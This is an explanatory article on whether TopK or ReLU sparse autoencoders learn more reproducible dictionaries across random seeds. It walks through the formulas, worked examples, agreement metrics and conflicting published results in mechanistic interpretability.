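# TopK versus ReLU sparse autoencoders: which reproduces better across random seeds

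## What the two kinds of autoencoder do and what a seed changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It has one hidden layer, much wider than its input, and reconstructs each input from the few hidden units that the input activates. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow, use SAEs in the hope that each hidden unit will correspond to one recognizable thing in the larger network, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a type of punctuation.

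Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random starting weights often learn different hidden units, so a single training run may not give a definitive list. Two common designs, the ReLU SAE and the TopK SAE, keep the number of active units small in different ways, and one may therefore give more repeatable results than the other.

### From activations to a dictionary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers for every token. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model still used in many SAE experiments, $d$ is 768.

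Interpreting a network neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) call this polysemanticity and suspect that it is caused by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

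In this picture, an activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. When the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it holds more directions than $x$ has entries, the same vector can be written as more than one sum. In a plane, for example, (1, 1) is one step east plus one step north, or a single longer step north-east if the dictionary includes that direction. Sparsity favours the sum with fewer parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, accordingly describes the SAE as classical sparse coding applied to network activations instead of images or audio.

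An SAE's encoder turns $x$ into $n$ numbers, one for each hidden unit, or latent, and most of them are zero. The decoder holds a column of $d$ numbers for each latent and rebuilds $x$ by adding up the columns in proportion to the latents' values. These columns are the dictionary, which the SAE learns from data while the language model stays frozen. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), researchers interpret a latent in a trained SAE by collecting the inputs that activate it most, or by intervening on the model along the latent's decoder direction. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features.

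How far those latents are the model's own features matters for what people do with them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the strongest hope as listing every feature of a model and using the list to check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the target as a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and atomic. They add that even more modest uses, such as steering a model or removing a bias, assume that the features are stable. Someone who has spent weeks labelling the latents of one SAE would also like the labels to still apply after retraining.

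The training objective measures only reconstruction and sparsity, which is not always enough to identify individual features. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### The two activation functions

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give both designs in one notation. Their ReLU baseline follows the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023):

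$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, and the two $b$ terms are offsets that training also adjusts. The entries of $a$ are the pre-activations. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training minimizes

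$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the latents, weighted by $\lambda$. This norm is the sum of the latents' absolute values (here just their sum, since none is negative). The code is sparse mainly because of the L1 penalty, since the squared error alone does not favor using few latents.

The TopK SAE has the same decoder and a simpler loss:

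$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, with $k$ chosen by the experimenter. Makhzani and Frey introduced the idea in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014) and tested it on image data, including handwritten digits. They used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, whereas Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then train the two separately. Gao and colleagues also found that leaving out $b_{\text{enc}}$ made no difference to the error at convergence.

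In a ReLU SAE, whether a latent is active depends only on its own pre-activation, while in a TopK SAE it also depends on the pre-activations of all the other latents. A TopK latent with a pre-activation of 0.4 on two tokens may therefore be active on one and zero on the other.

### One input through both

As an invented example, suppose an SAE with four latents receives the activation vector $x = (3.3, 1.6)$. Its decoder columns are the unit vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). With $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$, the encoder produces the pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The TopK version uses $k = 2$, and the ReLU version uses $\lambda = 0.15$.

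ReLU turns the pre-activations into the latents (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0). The reconstruction is 3.0 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 1.52). It differs from $x$ by (0.06, 0.08), a squared error of 0.01. The latents sum to 4.6, so the penalty is 0.69 and the loss is 0.70.

TopK turns the same pre-activations into (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (3.0, 1.2), which is off by (0.3, 0.4). The loss is just the squared error, 0.25.

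Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For an active latent $i$ with decoder column $v_i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the latent's value is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2\,v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + \lambda$$

with the $\lambda$ absent for TopK. A negative derivative means that a training step pushes the latent's value up. An inactive latent passes no gradient to its encoder row, and its decoder column gets none either, since the column had no part in the reconstruction.

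| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU value | ReLU gradient | TopK value | TopK gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | +0.03 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.01 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0 | none |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

In the TopK SAE, the missing part of $x$, (0.3, 0.4), points exactly along latent 3's column, so a value of 0.5 there would remove the error. Latent 3 still gets no gradient from this input, because its pre-activation ranks third and, as Makhzani and Frey specify, the error propagates back only through the $k$ largest pre-activations. Its weights will change on other inputs, where it ranks in the top two. In the ReLU SAE, latent 1 has a positive derivative, so a training step lowers its value, although a higher value would fit $x$ better. The L1 term outweighs the error term, and the resulting bias towards small values is called shrinkage.

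### Sparsity, fit and housekeeping

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. On the input above, 3 latents are active for ReLU and 2 for TopK. Choosing $k$ sets L0 in advance for a TopK SAE, but the L0 that a given $\lambda$ produces in a ReLU SAE is known only after training. Comparing the designs at equal sparsity therefore requires training several ReLU SAEs with different values of $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues swept five values on GPT-2 small and had to interpolate between the results.

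Explained variance (EV) is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, or one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. A high EV doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by packing its columns densely in every direction, yet be of no interest.

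Decoder columns are normally constrained to length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, making a latent's column ten times longer and its value ten times smaller would cut that latent's contribution to the penalty by nine tenths. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but Gao and colleagues also rescale their columns after every step because it slightly reduces the error. The constraint also makes runs easier to compare. Paulo and Belrose explain that it removes the freedom to trade scale between encoder and decoder, so each column represents only a direction.

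A dead latent never or almost never activates. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. If every input gave latent 4 a negative pre-activation, it would receive no gradient and would probably stay dead. One remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE missed, which gives them a gradient again.

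### What a seed changes

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws. In an SAE, the seed determines the initial weights. In Gao and colleagues' recipe, the generator draws a direction for each decoder column uniformly at random, and each encoder row starts parallel to the matching decoder column. A new seed therefore gives all $n$ latents new starting directions.

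To isolate the effect of initialization, an experiment must hold everything else fixed. Paulo and Belrose used the same model, the same layer and the same data in the same order. A blog post from EleutherAI, their research group, follows the same protocol, including the order of the batches. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also keep data and hyperparameters identical across seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), however, the seed determined both the initial weights and the choice of dataset samples. Agreement between runs under that protocol is, if anything, more impressive, but disagreement could come from either the weights or the data.

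Keeping the seed constant can mislead as well. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work that aligned latents between SAEs on adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the collection were initialized with the same seed, and they conclude that the good alignment probably depends on this.

Paulo and Belrose explain that the starting point can still matter after billions of tokens because the loss is not convex. It has many local optima, and training from different places can settle in different ones. They add that one might have expected those optima to overlap more than they do. The worked example suggests that early chance differences can persist because latents that happen to rank high receive gradient, which can keep them ranking high. Makhzani and Frey describe this happening when $k$ is very small, with training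 reinforcing the units it picked early and leaving the others unadjusted. But the ReLU loss has local optima too, and this argument does not settle which design is more repeatable.

### Why the order of latents carries no meaning

Swapping latents 1 and 3 in the worked example, encoder rows and decoder columns together, doesn't change the reconstruction. The two largest pre-activations are the same wherever they appear in the list, and the reconstruction is a sum over latents, so their order doesn't matter. Four latents have 24 orderings, all of which compute the same function, and an SAE with $n$ latents has $n!$.

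Latent 7 in one run therefore has no special relation to latent 7 in another. Comparing latents by position would show disagreement even between two dictionaries that differed only in order. Researchers first match each latent to a counterpart in the other run, then measure how close the two are. Song and colleagues define two dictionaries as equivalent when their columns agree up to a reordering and a non-zero scaling factor for each column.

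Published results conflict on whether TopK or ReLU SAEs learn more similar dictionaries when only the seed changes. Song and colleagues find TopK more consistent, while Paulo and Belrose find that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable.

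## How agreement between two runs is measured

The three papers at the centre of the dispute over TopK and ReLU SAEs all measure agreement using the cosine similarity of two decoder columns, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for columns that point the same way, 0 for columns at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, and for columns of length 1 it equals the dot product. Two runs with 16,384 latents each give a table of about 268 million similarities, and each paper summarises that table differently.

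### Hungarian matching and PW-MCC

Song and colleagues pair every latent in one run with exactly one latent in the other and choose the pairing with the largest total similarity. Checking all $n!$ pairings is impossible, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without doing so. An invented example with two latents per run shows what it does:

| | Run 2, latent a | Run 2, latent b |
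|---|---|---|
| Run 1, latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Run 1, latent 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Latents 1 and 2 both have latent *a* as their nearest neighbour, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing 1 with *a* and 2 with *b* gives a total similarity of 1.00. Pairing 1 with *b* and 2 with *a* gives 1.65, so the algorithm selects this pairing, even though latent 1 is not matched with its nearest neighbour.

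The pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average similarity under the best pairing. For decoder columns $a_i$ in one run and $a'_j$ in the other,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\sigma(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\sigma(i)}\|}$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all reorderings of the $n$ latents. In the example it is 0.825. The absolute value means that two columns pointing in opposite directions count as a perfect match. That is generous for an SAE, whose latents cannot go negative: a column $v$ can push the reconstruction towards $v$ but never towards $-v$. The other two papers keep the sign.

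The computation needed for matching grows with the cube of the dictionary size. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues used dictionaries of 65,536 latents, which take about 64 times as much computation to match as dictionaries of 16,384. They compared two seeds for this model instead of three and reported only final scores.

Similar directions matter only if they go with similar meanings, which Song and colleagues tested. They sorted matched pairs from two TopK runs by cosine similarity. GPT-4.1 then described each latent from the ten passages that activated it most and rated how alike the two descriptions in each pair were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs between 0.07 and 0.11 averaged 1.71. Each average covers only 20 pairs, and the same model wrote and rated the descriptions, but the gap is large. There were exceptions, such as a pair outside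 the top group that scored 9, in which both latents respond to the word "yellow".

### Mean maximum cosine similarity

An older measure, mean maximum cosine similarity, lets every latent take its nearest neighbour:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\cos(a_i, a'_j)$$

In the example, both latents are matched to a, and the mean is 0.875. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the measure to the first public report on SAEs for interpretability, from 2022. The measure takes less compute than a Hungarian matching, but several latents in the first run can be matched to the same latent in the second. If the first run has three near-copies of a direction and the second has one, all three copies count as found.

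### The shared fraction

Paulo and Belrose count latents instead of averaging similarities. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder columns and once on the encoder rows, which gives two pairings, $\sigma_{\text{dec}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{enc}}$. Latent $i$ is shared if

$$\sigma_{\text{dec}}(i) = \sigma_{\text{enc}}(i), \qquad \cos_{\text{dec}} \ge 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos_{\text{enc}} \ge 0.7$$

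One cosine compares the matched decoder columns, and the other compares the matched encoder rows. The shared fraction is the fraction of latents that pass all three tests. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can diverge during training, so testing both excludes pairs of latents that write the same direction into the reconstruction but respond to different inputs.

Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, had a shared fraction of 42%. Similarities fell into two clusters, one high and one low. The average cosine was 0.72 for pairs on which the two matchings agreed and 0.33 for pairs on which they disagreed. A cut-off makes sense for data like these, but 0.7 is a fairly lenient standard of sameness, since two columns with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart.

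A latent with no counterpart in a second run may have one in a third. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues ask how often each latent comes back. They choose one run as the anchor, train $N$ more with other seeds, and count the runs in which latent $i$ has a close neighbour:

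$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(a_i^{(0)}, a_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As in MMCS, several latents can match the same latent in the other run, and matching uses only the decoder. A latent is stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The main experiment has 96 runs, which gives 95 comparisons, so a stable latent must reappear in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most 4.

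The mean of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents is the average share of the anchor's latents that have a close neighbour in another run, so it resembles a shared fraction without the encoder test. In the main experiment, a TopK SAE on GPT-2, it was about 0.75. The mean does not show how $\hat{p}_i$ is distributed. It is 0.5 if half the latents always reappear and half never do, which makes 50% stable and 50% unstable. It is also 0.5 if every latent reappears half the time, but then almost no latent is stable or unstable. A researcher who wants to know which labels will still apply after retraining needs to distinguish these cases.

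Estimating the probability that a latent reappears in another run takes many runs. Three SAEs give only two comparisons, so a latent whose true probability is 0.5 has a one-in-four chance of appearing in both and being wrongly counted as stable. With 95 comparisons, the standard error for such a latent is about 0.05.

### How the measures can rank two designs oppositely

Suppose we train two architectures, A and B, twice each. In A, 70% of latents match at a cosine of 0.95, and the other 30% are dead and match at 0.15. In B, half match at 0.99 and half at 0.65. Assume the encoder rows have the same cosines as the decoder columns. The PW-MCC of A is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.71, and that of B is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.82.

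| | PW-MCC | Shared at 0.7 | Shared at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all latents | 0.71 | 70% | 70% |
| B, all latents | 0.82 | 50% | 100% |
| A, without dead latents | 0.95 | 100% | 100% |

B scores higher on PW-MCC, but A has the higher shared fraction. PW-MCC averages the cosines, so the latents in B's weaker half still contribute 0.65 each. The shared fraction counts only matched latents, so a cosine of 0.65 adds no more than one of 0.15. If the same latents matched in every further run, A would also have the higher stable fraction, at 70% against 50%.

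Dropping the dead latents puts A ahead on both measures. Whether to drop them depends on what the SAE is used for. Nobody labels a latent that never activates, so its failure to reappear doesn't matter for interpretation. But A has fewer usable latents than its nominal width, and a fair comparison should report that too. The choice matters in practice because Song and colleagues attribute part of their ReLU SAEs' low score to latents that rarely or never activate.

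The published results also divide by measure. The paper that favours TopK reports a mean, and the two that favour ReLU count latents above a threshold. The papers differ in many other ways, so the choice of measure may not be the whole reason for the split. The exact threshold does not seem to matter within Gerasimov and colleagues' results, since the order of the SAE types stayed the same at every threshold they tried.

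### The chance level

Unrelated dictionaries do not score zero on PW-MCC or MMCS. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for $d = 768$. But each latent gets the best of $n$ candidates, and the largest of $n$ such cosines is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9.70}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

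for $n = 16{,}384$. The formula runs slightly high, and a finer calculation gives about 0.14. This is why the example set the dead latents of A at 0.15. One-to-one matching can go lower still, because the last latents must take whatever partners remain, and the worst matches in Song and colleagues' TopK runs had cosines of about 0.07.

In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a cosine threshold of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so the shared fraction expected by chance is effectively zero. The chance level of the averaged measures depends heavily on the dimension. One of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests uses 16 directions in 8 dimensions, where the nearest of 16 random directions has an expected absolute cosine of nearly 0.7. An average score of 0.6 would therefore be strong evidence of agreement in GPT-2 but almost no evidence in that test.

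The calculation also assumes that directions spread evenly around the origin. Language-model activations often have a large mean, and dictionaries whose columns lean towards that mean will look similar whatever the columns encode. Brzozowski and Chung measured this effect on Pythia 160M using centroids, the centres of clusters of activations. The average cosine between two centroids was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean activation. The problem is greatest for methods that keep decoder columns close to the data, but it is a reason to check whether the activations were centred before trusting any cosine score.

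### Whether the matching rule matters

Nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching gave nearly the same results on the SAEs where researchers have compared them, though in principle they could differ considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their matching with the Hungarian algorithm and found an overlap of 0.978 between the two sets of matched latents, where 1 means identical sets. Paulo and Belrose found that their shared fraction barely changed when they used maximum cosine similarity instead. For most latents, the nearest neighbour was also the Hungarian partner, and the exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour was already matched to another latent.

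Evidence on how the matching method affects ReLU SAEs is missing. Paulo and Belrose compare nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching only for TopK, and Gerasimov and colleagues give one overlap figure without naming the SAE type, though their default is TopK. If ReLU dictionaries contained more near-copies of the same direction, nearest-neighbour matching would inflate their scores, since every copy could be matched to the same partner. This cannot fully explain the ReLU results, because Paulo and Belrose used Hungarian matching, which is one-to-one, for their main analysis and also found ReLU ahead. It could still inflate ReLU's margin in Gerasimov and colleagues' numbers, and rerunning their comparison with one-to-one matching would show whether it does.

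### Agreement that comes from a shared start

A high agreement score is evidence of reproducibility only if the runs started from different initializations. Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, doesn't meet this condition because its SAEs share a seed.

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025, partly to make dictionaries more reproducible. Each decoder column is a weighted average of fixed reference points, sometimes with a small correction. The reference points are centroids from k-means clustering, and each column starts training equal to one of them. Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run uses the same centroids, so two runs have identical decoders before training.

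They tested how much of the reported stability comes from this. On Pythia 160M they tracked the distance between two runs, defined as one minus MMCS, over 50 million tokens:

| SAE | Starting decoder | Distance over training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | Starts high, ends at about 0.17 |
| Archetypal TopK | Same centroids in both runs | Zero throughout |
| Archetypal TopK | Random | About 0.88 at first, ends at about 0.35 |

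The starting distance of 0.88 corresponds to a cosine of 0.12, roughly the chance level for 4,096 latents. From a random start, runs with the archetypal constraint ended further apart than ordinary TopK runs. In a separate experiment, Brzozowski and Chung started ordinary TopK SAEs from the shared centroids, without the archetypal constraint. On Pythia activations, these runs ended at a Hungarian distance of 0.112, compared with 0.170 for the archetypal SAE and 0.200 for TopK from random weights. The ranking was the same on image-model activations. The experiments were small, covering one layer of one language model and one class of images with no hyperparameter search, but they show that a shared start can produce agreement by itself.

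Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs with different starts become more alike during training. Plotting agreement throughout training helps tell them apart, because agreement between runs that stabilize starts near chance and rises.

This problem does not explain the conflict over whether TopK or ReLU reproduces better. Brzozowski and Chung read Song and colleagues' code and found that each run gets its own initial weights but the data order stays fixed, as in the other two papers.

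### A control with a random transformer

Two runs could also agree because of something in the text or the training procedure that has little to do with what the language model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues checked for this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. The stable fraction fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable over a wide range of cosine thresholds, while a large stable subset remained on the trained GPT-2.

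Automatic interpretation detected the difference less reliably. In this method, a language model describes a latent, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the latent activates. SAEs trained on the random GPT-2 could still score highly, so a latent may have a convincing description but not reappear when the SAE is trained with another seed.

The control used Gerasimov and colleagues' default set-up, a TopK SAE, so it does not show whether a ReLU SAE's agreement would also collapse on a random transformer. If ReLU runs agreed well even there, some of their advantage over TopK runs would come from the L1 objective or the input statistics, and a higher stable fraction would be weaker evidence that they had found the model's own features.

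## Experiments in which TopK dictionaries agree more

The main evidence for TopK comes from Song and colleagues, who compared the two designs on synthetic data with known features and on activations from two language models. They released a preprint in 2025 and published a revised version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The scores are the same in both, but the revision makes narrower claims for TopK.

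### A test with known features

A language model's true features are unknown, so two SAEs that agree could both be wrong. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by using synthetic data with known features. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and generated 50,000 data points. Each point was the sum of 3 randomly chosen directions, each multiplied by a random number from a normal distribution. They then trained SAEs with 16 latents from 5 different seeds.

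They scored recovery with the PW-MCC formula, but matched the learned columns to the true directions instead of to another run's columns. The TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and the ReLU SAEs 0.63. Agreement between runs settled at similar values, so they use PW-MCC as a stand-in for recovery when the true features are unknown.

A score of 0.63 is close to chance, which is about 0.6 for one-to-one matching in so few dimensions. The ReLU SAEs therefore seem to have ended training with little of the true dictionary. Song and colleagues report that the score peaked at 0.72 earlier in training and then fell.

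Poor tuning could explain this failure. Song and colleagues trained the TopK SAEs with $k = 3$, the true number of active features. The ReLU SAE's penalty weight $\lambda$ has no such obvious value, and they describe no search for a good one in this test. For later synthetic experiments, they list a single L1 coefficient, 0.1. They tried six penalties for the ReLU SAE on language-model activations, so the synthetic comparison involved less tuning.

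The signs of the data may also have put the ReLU SAE at a disadvantage. A normal distribution gives negative numbers half the time, so a true direction $v$ often enters a data point as, say, $-2v$. ReLU latents cannot go negative, so covering both signs takes a second latent with column $-v$. Sixteen features that can take either sign therefore need 32 ReLU latents, but the SAE had 16. In their proofs, Song and colleagues use a TopK encoder that picks the largest pre-activations by absolute value and keeps their signs, so it needs only 16 latents. Elsewhere they describe TopK as typically applied after a ReLU, in which case both SAEs would have had too few latents. If the synthetic TopK SAEs kept signs, part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.63 comes from the sign rule rather than the difference between TopK and an L1 penalty. Repeating the test with only positive values would resolve this uncertainty.

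Matching $k$ to the true sparsity also helped. In a separate experiment with 40 true features, 8 of them active at a time, Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with $k$ from 2 to 16. Recovery was best at $k = 8$ and fell steeply for smaller values and gently for larger ones, so they advise choosing $k$ about 1.2 to 1.5 times the suspected true sparsity when in doubt. The data again had only 8 dimensions, where any 8 linearly independent columns can rebuild any input exactly, so the result is weak evidence about language models with hundreds of dimensions. They did not run a matching sweep of $\lambda$ for the ReLU SAE.

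The TopK SAEs in the main test also had as many latents as there were true features. When Song and colleagues gave a TopK SAE 160 latents for 80 features, it still recovered the true directions well (0.95), but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With spare latents, several can fit the same feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different sets. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. A language model's true number of features is unknown, so one of these mismatched cases is probably closer to practice than the matched one. Neither mismatched case includes the ReLU SAE.

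### Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B

The real-data comparison does not depend on knowing $k$. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream (the running sum of vectors that each transformer layer reads from and adds to) after layer 8 of Pythia 160M and after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, with its copyrighted parts removed. For each design they tried six sparsity settings, from $k = 20$ to 640 for TopK and from $\lambda = 0.012$ to 0.06 for ReLU, and reported the setting with the highest PW-MCC.

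| | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation dimension | 768 | 2,304 |
| Latents | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Seeds | 3 | 2 |
| TopK PW-MCC | 0.818 ($k = 20$) | 0.790 ($k = 80$) |
| ReLU PW-MCC | 0.474 ($\lambda = 0.06$) | 0.572 ($\lambda = 0.03$) |
| Difference | 0.344 | 0.218 |

Both ReLU scores are far above chance, which is roughly 0.14 for the Pythia dictionaries and 0.1 for the Gemma ones. The ReLU SAEs therefore learned partly repeatable dictionaries, but much less repeatable ones than TopK by this measure. The cosines behind the Pythia average of 0.474 vary widely. Their histogram for matched ReLU pairs peaks at zero, while the TopK histogram is heavily skewed towards high values. Many ReLU latents had no real counterpart, and Song and colleagues link this to latents that almost never activate.

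TopK's lead shrank by about a third on the larger model, mostly because the ReLU score rose by 0.1. The model, the layer and the dictionary width all changed at once, so the experiments cannot show which change mattered. The Gemma result comes from only one pair of runs for each design, so there is no estimate of how much the score varies between pairs. Song and colleagues say that, in their experience, two or three runs have been enough for a stable average. If they are right, a gap of 0.2 is unlikely to be noise, although checking with a third Gemma seed would have taken little compute compared with the sweep.

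Their ReLU SAE differs a little from the standard one. Instead of fixing every decoder column at length 1, they multiply each latent's value by the length of its column before applying the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |z_i|\,\|v_i\|_2$$

This also stops training from lowering the penalty by rescaling, and cosine similarity ignores length, so the choice should have little effect on the scores. Their TopK SAE leaves out the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents, which, if anything, should have put TopK at a disadvantage.

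### Agreement over the course of training

Song and colleagues also plot PW-MCC throughout training on Pythia for these two designs and five others, averaged over the three seeds. Agreement rose steadily for all seven. Each run started from its own random weights, so shared initial weights cannot explain the rise.

The ranking of designs can change during training. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch rather than the number for each input, started below some of its rivals, later overtook them, and was still improving when training stopped at about 244,000 steps. A design that learns slowly may therefore look less repeatable in the final scores, taken at 500 million tokens, than it would after longer training. All the designs also used the same learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which may not suit them equally.

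### Whether matched latents mean the same thing

The GPT-4.1 ratings of matched explanations from Song and colleagues, on a scale from 1 to 10, cover five bins of pairs from two TopK runs on Pythia:

| Cosine of the matched columns | Pairs in the bin | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
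| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The rating rises with every bin and doubles between the last two. One of the most similar pairs, in which both latents respond to opening braces at the start of functions in code, got a 9. One of the least similar, in which one latent responds to mathematical markup and the other to the start of code blocks in Go and Rust, got a 2. Pairs in between often share a loose theme. For example, a pair with one latent for mentions of cancer and other diseases and another for scientific terms about important issues got a 5.

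The top bin, though, holds 83% of all pairs, and its rating comes from 20 of them. It is so wide that it includes the commonly used cut-off of 0.7, so the ratings cannot show whether a pair at 0.7 shares a meaning as reliably as a pair at 0.95. The check also covers only TopK SAEs, so it supports cosine similarity as a measure but doesn't show whether ReLU latents that match equally well would get equally similar explanations. And an explanation drawn from the ten passages that activate a latent most can miss what the latent does on weaker inputs. In the more cautious revised version, Song and colleagues call explanation similarity a partial proxy for whether a latent is useful in practice.

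The 83% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 42% shared fraction that Paulo and Belrose found for TopK SAEs on the same language model. They used a stricter cut-off, tested the encoder as well as the decoder, and used twice as many latents on a different part of the network, any of which could lower the number. Estimates for TopK SAEs alone therefore differ by about a factor of two.

### What the comparison holds fixed

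Song and colleagues compare each design at the sparsity setting that gave it the highest PW-MCC. They chose settings this way because PW-MCC falls if the SAE is either too sparse or not sparse enough, whereas reconstruction always improves with a larger $k$ or a smaller $\lambda$. This compares how repeatable each design can be within the settings they tried. On Pythia, the best setting for both designs was the sparsest one tested, so either design might have scored higher at an even sparser setting.

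The Pythia comparison does not control for sparsity or reconstruction. The TopK SAE has 20 active latents per token by construction, but the scores are reported without the L0 of the chosen ReLU SAE or the explained variance of either, so one might reconstruct the activations much better than the other. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency, and found that designs with similar reconstruction could differ a lot in PW-MCC, but they leave a systematic study to future work. The published scores therefore do not show which design is easier to reproduce at a given L0 and reconstruction quality.

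### What Song and colleagues conclude

Song and colleagues mainly conclude that suitable design and training choices can produce high consistency, and that researchers should routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They cite their TopK scores of about 0.8 as proof that high consistency is attainable. In the preprint, they also argue mathematically that TopK can be consistent because, under ideal conditions, any two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the columns.

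In the revision, Song and colleagues treat a high PW-MCC on language-model activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a guarantee, because nobody can check whether real activations meet the theorem's conditions. They do not claim that TopK is best overall, and they note that it can be sensitive to its settings. Their claim concerns only agreement between runs as measured by PW-MCC, which seems to be the right scope for their evidence. A reader who knows only the preprint could easily come away with a stronger view.

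The preprint also attributes Paulo and Belrose's lowest overlap between seeds, 30%, to ReLU SAEs. The revision keeps the number but removes the reference to ReLU. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable than TopK, so the original wording made their results look like support for TopK. Neither version discusses why the two groups disagree about which design is more stable.

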